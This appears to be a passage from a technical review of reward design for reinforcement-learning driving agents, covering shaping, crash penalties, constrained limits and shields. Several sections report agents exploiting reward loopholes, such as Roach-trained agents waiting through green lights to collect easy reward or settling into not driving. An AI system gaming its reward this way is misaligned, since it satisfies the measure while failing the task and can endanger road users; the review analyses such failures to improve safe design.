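One proposal is to express the task reward in money, so that different outcomes can be weighed against each other. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, saving a dollar's worth of time justifies a risk of death of at most about 1 in 11.6 million.

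### What later reviews and designs show

The audit covers papers published by about 2020, but later reviews describe similar problems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most designs add up their terms, which sets no priority between safety and progress. They found no general framework for testing a driving reward apart from the eight checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand. It isn't practical, for example, to check every traffic situation for behaviour that the reward encourages by mistake. They suggest using programs that generate critical scenarios as a first step towards automatic testing.

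*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats the warning that shaping can change which behaviour the reward favours. Its example is an agent that keeps following slow vehicles because it is rewarded for staying near the lane centre as well as for safety. The survey still considers shaping useful until a better method emerges. Neither review repeated the audit's calculations on a new sample, so they support its diagnosis but not its exact proportions.

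The 2024 review also recommends a penalty at every step for risky driving, such as a short time to collision. The audit would often count this penalty as shaping. It belongs in the task reward if the designer considers near misses bad in themselves, for example because they frighten passengers and pedestrians. If the designer cares about near misses only because they can lead to crashes, a correctly weighted crash penalty already accounts for them, and the designer can put the risk signal in a shaping potential instead.

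Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found a loophole in a popular CARLA reward called Roach. It pays the agent for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Some agents learned to wait through the short green phase so that they could collect this easy reward at the next red light. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the reward with

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalty factors) − T.

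The factors are between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward when the agent commits lesser violations, such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and subtracts T = 1 from the reward. Since a route yields a reward of at most 100, the agent can't collect reward forever by waiting.

This design follows the advice to reward outcomes, but it still fails the audit's preference check. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, compared with 0 for a parked car. If half the route remains and the only alternative is to wait until time runs out, a manoeuvre raises the expected score at any crash risk below 50/51, or about 98%. An agent that can finish without the risk has more reason to avoid a crash, because crashing forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that, early in training, the agent wouldn't be penalized for starting to drive.

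Another design, from *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), gives a reward of 25 for success, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these final rewards count, an agent that tries to finish earns more on average than one that earns nothing, as long as the risk of hitting a vehicle is below about 71% or, where the danger is to a pedestrian or cyclist, below 62.5%. This calculation leaves out the smaller rewards for speed and progress, and a separate limit on harm could rule out these risks.

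### When nobody has defined the task

Policy invariance compares two rewards, so it is meaningful only if the designer specifies which part of the reward defines the task. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight shaped rewards and found this distinction in none of the papers that used them. Most of those papers also evaluated their agents by measures other than the return. If such an agent crashes often, a reader can't tell whether it failed to maximise its reward or the reward favoured crashing.

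Some recent designs still don't distinguish shaping terms from the task reward. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds together rewards for progress and speed, a penalty for distance from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty. If only the final term defines the task, the lane penalty is a shaping term with no guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the whole sum defines the task, nothing is shaping, and a car loses task reward when it moves over to give a cyclist more room. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, classifies reward terms by their purpose and by whether they are dense or sparse, but readers can't tell from either label whether a term is part of the task.

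The word "shaping" doesn't guarantee an unchanged optimal policy either. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to assess driving scenes, the agent receives a "shaping reward" between 0 and 1 at every step without a crash. A crash brings a penalty instead. The paper reports that agents learned to drive safely even with the penalty set to zero. This is plausible, because the agent gets no further reward after a collision. If it would otherwise earn 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99, it loses about 0.5/0.01 = 50 in discounted future reward by crashing.

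The "shaping" therefore supplies the whole objective. The paper claims only that the reward doesn't prevent the learning algorithm from converging, not that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. An algorithm can still converge on a dangerous policy.

### Crashes before and after training stops

Even with a perfect task reward, policy invariance doesn't limit how often the agent crashes while it learns. In the lava experiments, for example, a potential that followed the terminal rule more than doubled early deaths. In a simulator, crashes waste only training time, but an agent that continues learning on a public road can hurt people.

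Designers also deploy agents that have not reached the optimal policy, and a policy with a slightly lower return can be much less safe. If a crash lowers the return by 50, a policy can fall 0.5 short of the optimum by driving a little too slowly or by crashing on an extra 1% of trips. Potential-based shaping preserves the size of this shortfall but doesn't reveal its cause, so the designer has to count crashes separately.

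Jaeger and colleagues show how far training can stop from the optimum. They trained agents with PPO on 10 million steps, using either 256 or 1,024 steps per network update. The table gives the average driving score over five runs, on a scale where 100 means completing every route without a violation.

| Reward | 256 steps per update | 1,024 steps per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

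With the larger updates, agents trained with the Roach reward settled into not driving on many routes, which still earned them good rewards for position and direction. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but couldn't steer. With the smaller updates, the simple reward did worse than Roach, so dense guidance helped there. The simple reward's best score was only four points above Roach's best. Much of the final system's lead came from training on 300 million steps, which raised its score to 64.

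### Limits on expected harm

A designer who can't find the right crash penalty can set a limit on crashes instead. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward. It must maximise its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a crash ends the episode, the expected undiscounted total is the probability of crashing.

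Suppose a car has two routes and the limit is a 0.5% chance of a crash.

| Policy | Task return | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fast route | 1 | 2% |
| Always the slow route | 0.6 | 0.1% |
| The fast route on 21% of trips | 0.68 | 0.5% |

The last policy is the best one allowed. Many algorithms find it by subtracting a multiplier λ times the cost from the return. They raise λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is below it. Here the two routes tie at a λ of about 21. This is in effect the crash penalty that matches the limit, so the designer didn't have to guess it.

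Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, combine such limits with a potential. They adapt HPRS, the method that ranks driving requirements, by moving the safety requirements into the costs and leaving only the target and comfort in the potential Ψ. The shaping term γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) is added to the reward but not the costs. They state that an optimal policy for the shaped problem is also optimal for the original one. This holds because the costs, and therefore the allowed policies, stay the same, and the shaping term doesn't change how those policies rank.

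The result again depends on the terminal rule, but their formula doesn't specify the potential of the final state.

Berducci and Grosu also check each new policy before the agent uses it. The program uses runs recorded with the old policy to estimate the new policy's expected cost and to calculate an upper bound on it with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. It accepts the new policy only if the bound is no higher than the allowed cost. On a cart-pole task with a badly chosen learning rate, the cost swung wildly under an ordinary policy-gradient method, while the checked method improved steadily. With a well-chosen learning rate, both methods worked, but the checked one was slower. Berducci and Grosu tested the shaping and the checks separately and left driving for future work.

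There are several objections to relying on such limits:

- The limit applies to the average, so the best policy may use up all the risk it allows. In the table, the car takes the dangerous route on a fifth of its trips even though a safer one is available.
- Discounting the cost makes late crashes count for less. At γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a crash, so a limit of 0.01 would allow a crash probability of about 7.5% at that point.
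- Crashes are too rare for small samples. Even without any crashes, a designer needs about 3,000 trips to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%. Berducci and Grosu's bound adds a multiple of the observed spread to the average cost. If the recorded trips contain no crashes, both are zero, so the bound is zero however few trips there were.
- Accepting only policies that are no worse than the last one doesn't make the first one safe. In the cart-pole test, the agent started with random actions.

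### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks the agent's actions while it drives and blocks the unsafe ones. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. Unlike a limit on average cost, a shield acts at each step, including during training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) tested this with a simulated car that learned to drive clockwise around a block. The shield only had to detect which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the run. This was an easy case for a shield because walls don't move.

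A designer can add a potential to a shielded task without changing which permitted policy is best. Blocking an action removes some trajectories, but the shaping rewards still telescope along the rest. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves more generally that a bounded potential preserves the optimal policies of every decision process with a given set of possible transitions. The best permitted policy may still differ from the best policy without the shield, because the shield may rule that policy out. If the shield replaces an action, a state-based potential needs no correction, because the shaping reward depends only on the state the car was in and the state it actually reached.

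Some shields also change the reward. The "informed" shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the agent a negative reward for each action it blocks. If the program records the penalty only against the blocked action, the permitted actions keep their values. But if the program adds the penalty to the reward for entering the state, the agent learns to avoid places where the shield blocks many actions, such as narrow streets, even when driving there is safe. The designer could warn the agent without changing the best permitted route by using a potential that is lower in states with more blocked actions.

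Evaluating the agent without the shaping term also helps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) trains agents with dense rewards, mostly based on the distance to a target, but evaluates them on the original sparse-reward task.

Combining a shield with a potential doesn't guarantee that the agent learns well. *RECREG* (2026), a shielding method that can take over to bring the agent back to safety, was tested with two kinds of potential-based shaping. One, based on the shortest path through an automaton that tracks the task, made learning slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy. With another algorithm, QL-λ, the same shaping made the agent settle on the safest possible behaviour and earn no reward. The second kind improved the results of both algorithms.

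The main objection to shields is that they depend on the quality of their information about the road. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 3 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a shield whose data arrives 0.2 seconds late has to allow for that distance. *Towards Responsible AI* develops shields for delayed observations and tests them in CARLA. The paper calls this the first use of shields for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators, so the evidence on shields in driving is still recent.

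Other road users are harder to predict than fixed obstacles. A shield designed for the worst possible behaviour from every driver may never let the car join a busy road, while one designed for normal behaviour can fail when someone runs a red light. In the tests by Jaeger and colleagues, one of the two main remaining failures was other cars rear-ending the agent after a third car ran a red light. Braking, which a simple shield would treat as the safe choice, can make such a crash more likely.
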